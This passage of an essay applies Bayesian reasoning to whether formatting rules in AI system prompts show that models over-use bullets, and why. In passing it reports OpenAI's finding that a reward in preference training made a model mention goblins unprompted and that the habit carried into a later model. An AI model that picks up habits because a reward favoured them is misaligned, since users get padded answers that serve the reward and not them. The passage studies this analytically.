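The ban on goblins and pigeons belongs in the top row or above it, because a company would almost never write it without a reason. A request to use the minimum formatting needed for clarity belongs much lower, because many editors would write that for anyone. If companies write such a rule just as often for models without the habit, the rule is no evidence of the habit.

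Estimates of the second column can reasonably differ. Askell's comments on the Claude 3 prompt support a low estimate, because nearly all of that prompt's instructions on behaviour corrected something. But that prompt was short. By May 2025, according to Breunig, a leaked copy of Claude's full prompt ran to 16,739 words, compared with 2,218 for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. Nearly 80% of Claude's prompt concerned tools, but a company that writes instructions at this length will probably include some that correct nothing.

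How sure a reader should be also depends on what they already believed about language models. With the same likelihood ratio of 2.5, someone who was 80% sure that the model over-formats should become 91% sure, while someone who was 20% sure should rise only to 38%.

Anthropic carried much of the same text from one Claude prompt to the next, so the later copies of the rule add little evidence, and applying the ratio again for each one would be a mistake. If five companies had each decided independently to write the rule, it would be right to multiply the odds by 2.5 five times. That would raise them by a factor of about 98 and turn an even chance into 99%.

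A prompt without the rule is also weak evidence. On the original numbers, a company would leave the rule out 50% of the time if its model over-formats and 80% of the time if it doesn't. A missing rule would therefore lower the probability that the model over-formats from 50% to 38%. This is a reason not to conclude much from the lack of a formatting rule in xAI's published Grok prompts.

Anthropic's statement in a developers' guide that its earlier models overused bullets deserves far more weight than its rule. Suppose the company would make this statement 30% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 15, which alone turns even odds into a probability of 94%. Adding the rule raises this to about 97%. These numbers are also invented, but any sensible choice would give the statement more weight than the rule, because a company has little motive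 to invent a fault in its own models. The statement covers Anthropic's earlier models as a group and doesn't show that each of them overused lists in every kind of answer.

### Why the rule says so little about preference training

A rule against bullets may be evidence that a model over-formats, but it is almost no evidence of why, because a company that notices too many bullets is about equally likely to write the rule whatever caused them.

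The same calculation shows this. Suppose a reader begins with a 50% belief that the model over-formats, split into 30% that preference training caused it and 20% that something else did. The chance of a rule is 50% in both cases and 20% if the model doesn't over-format.

| Possibility | Belief before the rule | Chance of a rule | Belief after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-formats because of preference training | 30% | 50% | 43% |
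| Over-formats for another reason | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| Doesn't over-format | 50% | 20% | 29% |

Belief in the full claim, that preference training made the model over-format, has risen from 30% to 43%. The whole gain comes from the evidence that the model over-formats at all. That evidence doesn't favor preference training over the other causes, which have gained in the same proportion. Preference training is still one and a half times as likely as all of them together.

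A rule could be evidence of a habit's cause if one cause led to rules more often than others. Preference training might lead to them more often if a company trains each new model with the same reward, because the habit would keep returning and the company would keep needing the rule. But reusing sample answers would have much the same effect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and that its sample answers were full of them. A reader can't tell from a prompt rule whether the reward is still in use or only its effects remain in the training data.

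OpenAI identified the cause of the goblins using internal evidence. It knew which users had seen them, could compare how its rewards scored answers with and without them, and could search the data used to train the next model. Lists would be harder to trace, because many rewards might favour them slightly and many of the lists would be useful. Unwanted mentions of goblins are easier to count, but OpenAI still had to check the creatures one by one, and it concluded that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.
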